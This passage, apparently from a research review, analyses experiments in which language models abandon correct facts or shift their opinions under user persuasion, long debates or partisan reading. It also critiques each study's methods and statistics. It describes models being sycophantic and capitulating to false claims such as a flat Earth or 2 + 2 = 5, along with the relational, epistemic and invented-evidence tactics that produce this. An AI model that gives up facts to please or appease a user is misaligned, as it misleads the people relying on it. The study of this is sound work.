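After the first message, which only states the false claim, the misinformed rate ranged from 4.1% for GPT-4 to 63.4% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. After four messages, GPT-4 still had the lowest rate, at 20.7%, and Llama-2-7B the highest, at 78.2%. ChatGPT's rate rose from about 29% to 50%. The bare claim accounts for about four fifths of Llama-2's final rate, a little over half of ChatGPT's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

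Some of these flips would probably have happened without any persuasion. GPT-4 had answered every question correctly when the researchers selected them, yet it failed about 5% in the opening belief check. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a setting that made its answers slightly more random. GPT-4's misinformed rate after one message, 4.1%, is no higher than that initial error rate. Chance errors also add up over repeated checks, because the procedure stops at the first wrong answer. A model that answers 2% of checks wrong by chance would reach a rate of almost 8% after four checks. The published rates don't subtract these errors. Chance can't account for ChatGPT's 50% or Llama-2's 78%, but it makes the lowest rates hard to interpret.

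### What repetition and argument each add

Every conversation starts with a bare assertion, and the later messages either repeat it or argue for it. The difference in misinformed rate between repetition and argument gives a rough idea of how much the arguments contribute. The table shows the rate after four messages on the Natural Questions items.

| Model | What the user claims | Repetition | Emotional | Credibility | Logical |
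|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The right answer is wrong | 13.7% | 28.0% | 45.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4 | A named wrong answer is right | 3.6% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
| ChatGPT | The right answer is wrong | 64.4% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 66.8% |
| ChatGPT | A named wrong answer is right | 43.4% | 40.6% | 48.5% | 58.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | The right answer is wrong | 81.5% | 80.7% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | A named wrong answer is right | 79.2% | 83.3% | 85.5% | 88.3% |

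Across five models and four question sets, logical appeals changed answers most often in 15 of 20 comparisons, and credibility appeals did in the other 5. The size of the advantage varied greatly. When the user denied the right answer, logical appeals changed GPT-4's answer nearly four times as often as repetition did, while for ChatGPT the difference was only 2.4 percentage points. Repetition alone changed ChatGPT's answer about two thirds of the time, which left little room for arguments to raise the rate.

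Repetition raised GPT-4's misinformed rate from about 2% to 3.6% on the questions with a named wrong answer. Xu and colleagues emphasise this doubling, but they also call GPT-4 nearly immune to repetition.

The strongest messages are labeled "logical", but they work largely by inventing facts. In an item about whether stealing a dog is a crime, the user cites the Libertalia Animal Ownership Act of 2018, which doesn't exist. The appeals also average over 200 words, while the repeated claim is one sentence. There is no neutral message of the same length for comparison, so some of the gap between argument and repetition could be due to length alone.

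GPT-4 was about three times as likely to give up an answer when the user only denied it as when the user named a replacement. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model can reject a specific falsehood, whereas a denial leaves many wrong answers open. Gupta and colleagues found what looks like the reverse, that naming a rival answer made models more likely to adopt it. However, they counted only moves to one particular answer, while in Farm any wrong answer counts.

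The belief check was necessary because ChatGPT's replies to the user did not reliably predict its next answer. In roughly a quarter to nearly half of the conversations, it agreed with the user at some point but still chose the right answer when asked. Xu and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for these cases, and found that it often occurred shortly before the model changed its answer as well.

They also tested ChatGPT without a conversation. On BoolQ questions, they told it to learn the false statement, repeated the statement five or ten times, and then asked the question directly. The misinformed rate was much higher than after ten turns of repetition in a conversation. ChatGPT evidently followed a text it was told to learn from more readily than a user it could reply to.

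### Does a larger model hold out longer?

In Farm, models that gave more correct answers at the start tended to keep more of them. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) retested this on six later models in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*. They combined BoolQ questions from Farm with medical research questions from PubMedQA and short social media posts from LatentHatred, which a model has to classify as implicitly hateful or not. They kept 1,236 items on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave its answer a probability of at least 95%. GPT-4o also wrote new persuasive messages for all of them.

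Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers recorded whichever word the model gave the higher probability. This removes most of the randomness that affects Farm. When they asked the question a fifth time with no new message, almost no further answers changed. This suggests chance errors were rare, at least among answers that had not changed in the first four rounds.

The robustness score is 100 minus the misinformed rate after four messages, so a higher score means more resistance. The table gives the scores for a standard Farm conversation, averaged over repetition and the three appeals.

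| Model | General facts (BoolQ) | Medical research (PubMedQA) | Hateful or not (LatentHatred) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The number at the end of most model names is the model's size in billions of weights. Qwen 2.5-7B has a higher average than two models about ten times its size, including another Qwen model. Huang and colleagues conclude that size doesn't guarantee resistance and that how developers train a model probably matters more.

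The conclusion holds across model families but is weakly supported within them. On general facts, the larger Qwen model resisted slightly more than the smaller one, and the larger Llama resisted far more than the smaller. The Qwen reversal comes from the other two sets, the medical questions and the hate-speech posts. An appendix lists different scores for Qwen 2.5-72B (71.5, 28.2 and 21.0). With those scores, the two Qwen models are level on medical questions, and the reversal comes entirely from the hate-speech posts. Whether a post is implicitly hateful is a matter of judgment, so a model that changes its answer hasn't been talked out of a fact.

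The medical scores are low for every model, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a warning about medical use. But the models may never have known the answers well. One question is whether mitochondria play a role in reshaping the leaves of the lace plant, and another is whether a particular bladder examination of children requires a preliminary X-ray. Few people outside the specialty could answer either. The 95% filter measured GPT-4o's confidence, not that of the model under test, and a model that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a small model abandoned something it knew or a lucky guess.

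Huang and colleagues also count when the flips occurred. Over all six models, 62% came after the first message, 29% after the second and 9% later. For Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% came after the first message, when the user had only stated a belief. For GPT-4o-mini, 19% came after the first message and 48% after the second, which contained the first real argument in three out of four conversations. The first-message shares for these two models are close to those in Farm, where the first message accounted for 81% of Llama-2's final rate and 20% of GPT-4's.

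Most of the answers that changed had done so by the second message, and a third or fourth appeal of the same kind changed few others.

### Changing the speaker, the wording and the model's instructions

The same experiment tested six changes to the standard conversation. In two, the user claimed either to belong to the model's own group or to have authority over it. In two others, the researchers reworded the messages to be more polite or to include statistics. In the last two, they used the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) to give the model low self-esteem or a tendency toward confirmation bias.

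No addition to the prompt lowered every model's robustness. The low self-esteem prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's robustness by about 19 points on average but slightly raised Qwen 2.5-7B's on general facts. A claim of authority raised Mistral 7B's robustness on general facts from 8.9 to 27.4, and politeness raised Llama 3.2-3B's from 4.3 to 23.5. When Huang and colleagues combined the most effective version of each addition, GPT-4o-mini's robustness on general facts fell to 49.4, compared with 64.5 under the most effective single addition. Mistral 7B was more robust to the combination than to the single addition that lowered its robustness most.

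Results this irregular are weak evidence about persuasion in general. They are easier to explain as the sensitivity to wording that Fouilhé and colleagues found with one-sentence claims.

### Was the conversation still in the context?

Huang and colleagues describe their belief check in two ways that seem to conflict. In the main text, they pose a separate question after each message and leave that question and its answer out of the conversation history, as in Farm. In an appendix, they write that they re-asked the original question "without persuasion context" to verify that the belief had changed, which, taken literally, means asking in a fresh session. The published wording of the check question doesn't show what came before it, so it can't establish which description is correct.

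The results indicate that the conversation was in the context during the check. In a fresh session, a model would nearly always give the same answer as at the start, regardless of how the user had argued. But Llama 3.2-3B gave up more than 95% of its correct answers on general facts, and the rates depended on how the user had argued. The appendix probably means only that the check question contained no new argument.

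Because the conversation is still in the context, the scores measure how strongly a persuasive text influences an answer while the model can read it. They don't show that the effect lasts once the text is removed, and they can't verify a "genuine" change of belief in the sense the appendix suggests.

Huang and colleagues write that they did not append the models' responses to the messages, but it is unclear whether they mean only the answers in the belief checks or everything the model wrote. If the model's replies stayed in the context, a concession in its second reply may have influenced the next check along with the user's arguments. The experiment would then measure the combined effect of the user's text and the model's own.

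A model can change its answer without changing its account of the facts, as one published conversation shows. The question is whether *The Terminal*, a film about a man stranded in an airport, was based on a true story, and the reference answer is yes. The user says it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini's first reply opens with "No" and then tells the story of Mehran Karimi Nasseri, the Iranian refugee who inspired the film. The belief check was still "yes" at that point and changed to "no" only after the fourth message. Even then, the model's reply described the film as inspired by a true story. The change was in whether the model judged those facts enough to call the film "based on a true story".

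### Asking the model how confident it is

Psychologists have found that people who reflect on how certain they are tend to resist persuasion better. Huang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models by asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with every answer. Average robustness to persuasion fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

Some drops are very large. On the hate-speech posts, Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 61.1 to 4.9 in the standard conversation. On general facts, GPT-4o-mini lost only about 1 point in the standard conversation, but it lost 49 when the system prompt also told it to show confirmation bias. The two least resistant models mostly improved. Mistral 7B rose from 8.9 to 45.2 on general facts, the largest change in either direction on that set without any added tactic.

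Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Stating a confidence score may bring out uncertainty that would otherwise have had no effect, the score may have little to do with how stable the answer is, or the extra task may interfere with keeping to the answer. Asking for a score also changes the format of the request, which can by itself affect how often a model abandons its answer, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. A control that asked for an unrelated number, such as the length of the question, would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of stating confidence.

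The scores are still somewhat useful as a warning sign. In most of the models, answers that the model kept through all four messages had started with higher confidence than answers it abandoned after the first. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in two small models, using the probability of the answer instead of a stated score. Qwen 2.5-7B is an exception, since the answers it kept longest began with the lowest confidence. A high score after a model changes its answer means very little. In one conversation about whether Tolkien's elves are immortal, GPT-4o-mini's confidence dropped from 5 to 4 when it switched to the wrong answer, then returned to 5 one message later.

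### Training a model to hold its ground

Xu and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's misinformed rate fell considerably when the system prompt included a warning that the user might be malicious and an instruction to check what it remembered before replying. Huang and colleagues compared a similar prompt with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). They collected conversations in which each model had given up a correct answer, trained it on 400 of them and tested it on another 100. In each training example, the target reply states the correct answer, names the user's tactic and repeats the answer.

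| Model | Robustness before | With the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the problem in GPT-4o-mini but barely reduced it in the two Llama models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with QLoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. This may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because QLoRA worked well on Mistral 7B.

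A one-sentence prompt instructing the model to keep to correct answers despite persuasive arguments did better than fine-tuning for three of the six models and nearly as well for the rest. It raised GPT-4o-mini from 60 to 95, which implies that the model still had the right answers available in most of the conversations where it had given them up. Without the prompt, it had been going along with the user's arguments.

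A model that learned never to change its mind would score 100 in this table, so a high score is not necessarily good. In every training example, the user is wrong and the model keeps its answer. One published example asks whether the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, are from San Francisco. The user gives an accurate history of the team's moves and argues that its present name stands for the whole of California. In the target reply, the model dismisses this as a rhetorical technique with no factual evidence. A fair test would also include users who are right. The DuET-PD benchmark, discussed again under warranted changes, does this.

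### Can a model be talked out of 2 + 2 = 4?

Most of the questions so far are trivia, and a model could plausibly be wrong about a film or a medical finding. Sokol and colleagues chose facts that are much harder to give up because so much else depends on them. They tried to get models to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They regard the Barcelona claim as the least fundamental of the five.

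The user in these conversations offers no evidence about the Earth or about arithmetic. The challenges are of four general kinds:

- Epistemic challenges question whether the model can know anything, given that it learned everything from data it can't verify.
- Relational challenges appeal to friendship or partnership and present agreement as a sign of trust.
- Concession challenges take something the model has already admitted, such as a lack of certainty, and demand that it apply the admission to the fact in question.
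- Meta-argumentative challenges criticise the way the model argues, for instance by pointing out that it concedes a point and then retreats to its original position.

Sokol and colleagues count a model as capitulating if it endorses the false claim or openly suspends judgment about the true one. They don't count a model that expresses some uncertainty but still affirms the fact, or one that accepts the false claim as an explicit hypothetical.

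The researchers first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Relational pressure, such as appeals to friendship and trust, was enough to make all eight give up the fact, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Several of these resisted the relational pressure, and some let the conversation fail rather than give up the fact. The researchers then turned to epistemic and meta-argumentative challenges. The models conceded general points about the limits of their knowledge, accepted that these points also applied to the fact at issue, and finally withdrew it. The researchers eventually got every model to capitulate.

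### Why one path to capitulation is not a rate

Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a capitulation at a given turn if it happened in any of the five runs. This suits their question of whether the models protect these facts under all conditions, because a single failure shows that they don't. The researchers acknowledge that this method doesn't show how often a model fails.

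"Every model capitulated" is compatible with very different levels of resistance if a single capitulation in five 20-turn conversations is enough to count. A model that capitulates in 2% of its replies has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in those 100 replies, assuming the replies are independent. It would then be counted the same as a model that capitulates in every reply. Real replies in one conversation are far from independent, so the 87% figure is only illustrative.

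The number of turns before capitulation isn't a standard measure either. Sokol and colleagues adapted the challenges to the model's replies and used stronger ones when the first failed, so the count reflects their choices as well as the model's resistance. They also describe the procedure inconsistently. According to their methods section, each run stopped at the first capitulation, but according to the caption to their main results, every dialogue continued for 20 turns. Only the second version could show a model returning to the correct answer after capitulating, and it would be useful to know how often that happened.

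The main results should also have counted the two kinds of capitulation separately. In one excerpt, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 declares that the Earth is flat after the user asks it to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data. In another conversation, GPT-4o only calls it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim about the Moon landing. A model that suspends judgment after a long argument about the limits of knowledge has conceded even less. A person who accepts a sceptical argument in a philosophy class might also say they are suspending judgment, yet continue to rely on the same facts in daily life.

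Sokol and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that none of the five facts works as a core belief, one that a thinker protects even when unable to answer an objection to it. The models defended each fact while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they had none left. That fairly describes the transcripts, but the user also repeatedly tells the model to drop its caveats and state the false claim outright. A model trained to do what users ask may comply for that reason, and the researchers list instruction following among the explanations they can't exclude. They also didn't put people through the same conversations, so the results don't show that humans would do better.

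### Have newer models become more resistant?

Newer models have probably become harder to talk out of facts when the pressure is social. All eight of the October 2025 models gave in to appeals to friendship and trust, while some of the February 2026 models withstood them. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and that Anthropic described testing its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns. Such training might explain the improvement, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

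It is harder to tell how much resistance has risen, because the only one of these experiments with 2026 models reports no rates. The two that do report rates used older models, and comparing them shows that newer models are not always more resistant, particularly if they are small. On Farm's BoolQ questions in 2023, GPT-4 had a robustness of 83 and ChatGPT 54. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper successor, reached 84 on a filtered version of the same questions, without a "don't know" option. Llama 3.2-3B scored 4, while the older but larger Llama-2-7B had scored 17.

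Resistance to a pushy user may not carry over to other kinds of text. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 study, models adopted the answers in most of the plausible false documents they read, with no user pressing them to agree. A model could learn to recognise flattery, claims of authority and demands for trust without getting better at judging whether a calm, well-written argument is sound. A better test of that judgement is to give a model a single counterargument without social pressure, as in the experiments discussed later in connection with self-attribution.

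## Do a model's opinions drift when it reads or debates at length?

Models often answer moral and political questions differently after a long debate or a partisan book, and even a two-sentence argument can change their answers. It is hard to tell how much of the change the text causes, because the largest experiment on this did not measure how often the models would have changed their answers without the text. These questions also have no agreed answers, so a changed answer can't be counted as an error the way it was in the experiments on facts.

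### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng and colleagues worked in three stages. They asked a model a set of questions, gave it an activity that filled its context with text, and then asked the same questions again. They used four activities:

- In a debate, two models take opposite sides and argue for ten rounds, by whatever means they like.
- In persuasion, one model spends ten rounds trying to change another's answer with a single assigned technique.
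- In reading, the model receives up to 80,000 words of a political work and summarises it.
- In research, the model looks up the same work on the web, collects material and writes a report.

The debate and persuasion tasks covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model would carry out and another would refuse. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether artists may stage a loud protest against surveillance while their sound permit is stuck in a backlog. For the reading and research tasks, the models said whether they supported or opposed 51 political positions, such as stricter gun control. Of the 14 works, seven were conservative, including Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven were progressive, including Marx's *Capital*.

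In one task that measured actions, the model staffs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny a traveller whose documents are missing. The judge, GPT-5-mini, counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. A denial is weak evidence of that view, since an official who favours open borders might also turn away someone without papers.

Each cell below gives the share of stated answers that changed, followed by the share of actions that changed.

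| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
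| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Several of these figures don't match the averages of the paper's book-by-book results. The two largest gaps are for reading, where those results average 10.4% for GPT-5's stated answers and 32.5% for Grok 4's actions. The 23.3% in the table equals the average of Grok's action results after research, so that figure may come from the wrong set of results.

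Each model's debate figure depends on its partner as well as on the model itself. GPT-5 apparently debated Claude, so its 54.7% and Claude's 24.9% probably come from the same debates. GPT-5's higher figure may mean that it is easy to persuade or that Claude is persuasive. Geng and colleagues add that Claude often refused the safety queries and tended to convince its partner that a request was harmful. They don't report results for the dilemmas and the safety queries separately, so part of GPT-5's shift may be a change in its willingness to carry out requests rather than in its moral opinions.

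All six models changed their stated answers less after doing research than after reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this to research agents collecting short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, so less of the original work reaches the context. A web search for a book also turns up reviews and criticism, which may not share the book's politics.

The model writes a summary after reading and half the arguments in a debate. Its second answers may therefore reflect its own words as well as the other author's, so neither test isolates the effect of someone else's text.

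### How many answers would have changed anyway?

None of the conditions repeats the questions without added text, so the percentages combine the effect of the text with ordinary variation between one answer and the next. That variation can be large for opinions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models a 42-question survey on topics such as human nature and the source of morality, ten times each and with no earlier conversation. Two runs of the same model differed on 13% of questions on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

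We can't just subtract 13% from the results in the table, because the models and questions were different. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also shuffled the answer options each time, which may have caused some of the changes. But every stated shift after research is below 13%, so those shifts could all be due to chance.

Asking a model for reasons may make its answers less consistent. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models each opinion question five times and scored how closely the answers agreed, with 1 meaning identical. Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 when the models answered directly. When the prompt had the models reason and then reconsider, scores fell for nine of the ten, to as low as 0.82. Answers that score 0.92 are less stable than the number suggests, since a model would get that score if about a third of its pairs of answers differed by one step on a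 five-point scale. Geng and colleagues asked for a reason before every answer, so their results may include some of this variation.

In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the lead author, Jiayi Geng, argues that the shifts are systematic and cites statistical tests with p-values below 0.05. The tests compare the share of changed answers with zero. A share can't be negative, so even random changes will push the average above zero, and the tests can't separate persuasion from noise. The article also calls the 80,000 words "training data", but the models only had them in context.

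The book-by-book results are better evidence. If the changes were all random, it shouldn't matter which book the model had read, but it mattered a great deal:

| Model | Stated answers changed after the least effective book | After the most effective book |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.9% | 43.2% |
| Grok 4 | 13.7% | 51.0% |

The middle column is a rough substitute for the missing control. It suggests that GPT-5 rarely changes these answers by chance, so most of the 31.4% it changed after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative plan for government, probably changed because of the book. Grok changed at least 13.7% of its answers after every book, so chance could explain about half of its 27.2% average. The substitute is rough because even the least effective book may have had some influence, and the lowest of 14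 results will be partly luck.

Geng and colleagues also point out that the answers moved in the direction of the text. This is good evidence that the progressive works persuaded the models, but weaker evidence for the conservative works, because the models started out mostly progressive. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are progressive and a random 10% of all answers flip. Then 8% of the answers become conservative and only 2% become progressive, a net move of 6 points to the right without any persuasion. Random flips would also move answers to the right after a model read Marx or Rawls, but they found that answers moved left on net after progressive reading, by about 15 points for Grok and 1.4 for GPT-5.

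Gemini's actions look much more like noise. They changed in 23% to 33% of tasks after each of the 14 books, and in about 24% on average after research. Geng and colleagues interpret gaps between shifts in stated beliefs and shifts in actions as a partial mismatch between belief and behaviour. For Gemini, a simpler explanation is that its choices vary from one run of the tasks to the next.

GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers in debate and 72.7% in persuasion, which is too often for ordinary random variation. Two independent draws between two options, made with the same probabilities, differ at most half the time. However, the researchers picked questions on which the models disagreed. If they judged disagreement from a single answer per model, some of those answers will be ones the model rarely gives. Such an answer tends to change back when the model answers again, and the experiment would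 count that as a shift.

### Does more text have a larger effect?

In the persuasion task, GPT-5 and Claude changed most of their stated answers in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing up to the tenth. Answers to factual questions also changed early, with most flips coming by the second message.

Geng and colleagues compared the effects of reading excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. The shift in answers generally grew with length for the conservative works, but for the progressive works it appeared early or not at all, probably because a model with mostly progressive answers has few left to move in that direction. The researchers chose works that had already produced observable shifts, so the comparison can't show whether length matters for a typical book.

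Another of their tests suggests that a few sentences can cause most of the shift. They identified the sentences in a text most closely related to each question, then either deleted them or gave the model only those sentences. Grok changed 27 of 30 answers after reading complete conservative works. It still changed 27 when the 200 most relevant sentences were deleted, and 23 when it was given only the ten most relevant. Geng and colleagues conclude that a work's general framing drives the shift more than its information on the topic. The deletions support that for Grok, but the ten sentences had nearly as much effect as the whole work, so either the general slant or the specific passages seem to be enough to change most answers.

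A long conversation can also change a model's opinions when nobody argues for a position. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages on any subject they liked. Afterwards, the six models they surveyed described the world as better and safer, and more often said that truth and morality are relative. The conversation changed more answers than its opening instructions did alone. Most models were not also tested with an equally long conversation on a neutral subject, so the content, the length, or both could be responsible.

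### Which persuasion technique works best?

The persuader in Geng and colleagues' experiment used one of five techniques: giving information, appealing to the other model's values, citing social norms, evoking empathy, or invoking respected figures. The persuasion column in the first table covers only the information technique.

| Model | Information | Values | Norms | Empathy | Respected figures |
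|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 60.8% | 62.9% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 41.7% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The effect of persuasion depends far more on the model being persuaded than on the technique, and no technique works best on every model. Information was the most effective technique on GPT-5 and the least effective on DeepSeek. The ranking also depends on the measure. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values moved its rating the most, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for information. The researchers compared the techniques' effects on actions only in GPT-5 and Claude, and found no significant difference between techniques in either model.

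### Arguments at a measured distance

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) directly varied how far a model's opinion had to move, which a choice between "support" and "oppose" doesn't show. They drew on the latitude of acceptance, the idea from social psychology that people are open to views near their own and reject those further away.

Their first study used 78 moral dilemmas and eight models. In one dilemma, a hospital has to choose between treating a single young adult and a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered with one digit from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second), and the researchers recorded the probability of each digit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't expose probabilities, so they sampled 20 answers instead. They then presented the dilemma again, with a reminder of the model's earlier rating and a one- or two-sentence argument for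 a different rating. The distance is the gap between these two ratings, so it is 4 if the model had answered 5 and the argument supports 1.

The main outcome is the change in the probability of the recommended rating:

ΔP(target) = P_after(target) − P_before(target)

The table gives this gain in percentage points for arguments on the opposing side.

| Model | 2 points away | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |
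|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 | 20.1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 19.6 | 26.2 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 12.0 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.9 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.2 | 18.3 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 47.1 | 33.8 | 15.6 | 4.8 | 8.3 |

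Most models readily adopted a nearby rating and seldom adopted a distant one. Comparing the columns for 2 and 6 points isn't entirely fair, because a distance of 2 is possible only if the model's own rating wasn't at an end of the scale, and a distance of 6 only if it was. The columns for 3 and 4 points are a fairer comparison because they cover almost exactly the same dilemmas. From 3 to 4 points, the gain fell in six of the eight models, stayed level in Phi-4 and rose in DeepSeek-V3.2.

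Lower quality doesn't seem to explain why the distant arguments failed. When Wang and Koch adjusted for the arguments' length, tone and judged persuasiveness, the distance effect changed by no more than 19% in any model.

Arguments for distant ratings still affected the models. When an argument recommended a rating four points from Claude Sonnet 4.5's original one, the original rating's probability fell by 34.5 percentage points and the recommended rating's rose by 0.2, so nearly all of the lost probability went to other ratings. Wang and Koch therefore also calculated how much of the gap between the original and recommended ratings the model's average rating closed. In seven models, it closed 31 to 50% of the gap when the recommended rating was one or two points away, and 7 to 38% when it was four or more points away.

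GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap when it was one or two points wide, and 24% when it was four to six points wide. The model therefore moved less than one point on the scale for the smaller gaps and roughly one point or more for the larger ones, so distant arguments moved its average rating at least as far as near ones did. The results are firm evidence that models rarely jump to a distant position, but much weaker evidence that distant arguments have little influence.

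Wang and Koch also conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views before they start to resist. They estimate the turning point at 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-5.4, but the margins of error overlap heavily.

Grok's ratings after reading conservative books don't fit this pattern. After *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, they moved an average of 56 points on a 100-point scale away from the side they started on, so many must have crossed more than half the scale. A book may be able to shift ratings that far even though two sentences can't, or Grok may have been answering as the book's authors would.

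### Why the pattern didn't carry over to facts

Wang and Koch repeated the experiment on four models with 17 factual questions, each with two possible answers, and found no consistent effect of distance. Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move toward the recommended rating at all. Wang and Koch take this as a sign that the effect is specific to moral judgment.

There are other explanations. The researchers kept only questions on which all four models strongly favoured the correct answer, and three of the models then hardly changed their ratings at any distance, so there was almost no effect for distance to reduce. Intermediate ratings are also odd for these questions, because a moderate preference for one answer makes sense in a dilemma but not when one answer is true. A better test would compare facts the model is unsure of with moral judgments it holds firmly.

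### What a changed opinion can mean

A model that switches its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Melbourne has become less accurate, whatever caused the switch. Accuracy can't settle whether a model has got worse when it opposed nuclear power and then supports it after reading a book. The model may have responded sensibly to a good argument, or it may have been nearly indifferent to begin with. Wang and Koch found that two rewordings of a scenario, with no added argument, changed a model's top rating in 25 to 50% of the dilemmas they checked. Keeping the original opinion isn't always better, either. As they point out, a view far from the model's own isn't necessarily wrong, so a model that discounts it for that distance may miss a legitimate correction.

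Flip rates for facts and opinions are also measured differently. In the Farm experiment, the rate covers only answers that changed from right to wrong, while Geng and colleagues count a change in either direction on any question. The questions differ too, since researchers usually pick facts that a model is sure of, while the debates used questions on which models disagreed.

Selection alone can create a large gap between how often facts and opinions flip. Suppose an argument divides the odds of a model's answer by four. A fact held with 95% probability has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 4.75 to 1, or 83%, so the model still gives the same answer. An opinion held with 55% probability falls to 23%, so the answer flips. The argument is equally strong in both cases, but a count of flips would record only the change in the opinion. GPT-4's misinformed rate of 20.7% in Farm and GPT-5's 54.7% after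 debate therefore don't show that opinions are easier to change than facts.

To compare drift on facts with drift on opinions, an experimenter would need questions of each kind that the model answers with similar confidence, and would need to subtract the change in odds caused by re-asking alone. For opinions, it would also help to give the model equally long texts on both sides of each question. Any drift that both texts produce would then cancel out, and the remaining difference would be due to their arguments.

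## Is the model persuaded, or only going along with the text?

Models seem to do both, and a changed answer alone can't show which happened. The number of answers that change often depends on who states the claim and whose view the question asks for, so part of what looks like persuasion is the model going along with a speaker, a task or a role. But some false answers persist when the speaker and the question are varied, and measurements of models' internal states have not settled whether those answers reflect persuasion.

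### Four explanations of a changed answer

Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Melbourne after reading the notice that the government has moved there. The model may have taken the notice as evidence about the world, deferred to the user who supplied it, treated it as a premise to answer from (as in a reading test), or played the part of someone who believes it. These explanations predict different answers when the experimenter changes the question.

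| Explanation | What should weaken the change | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A worse argument, or a good one for the other side | Asking for the model's own view |
| Deference | Removing the speaker | Removing the speaker's reasons |
| Premise | Asking for the model's own knowledge | Changing the speaker |
| Role | Giving the model a different part | Having another model write its earlier lines |

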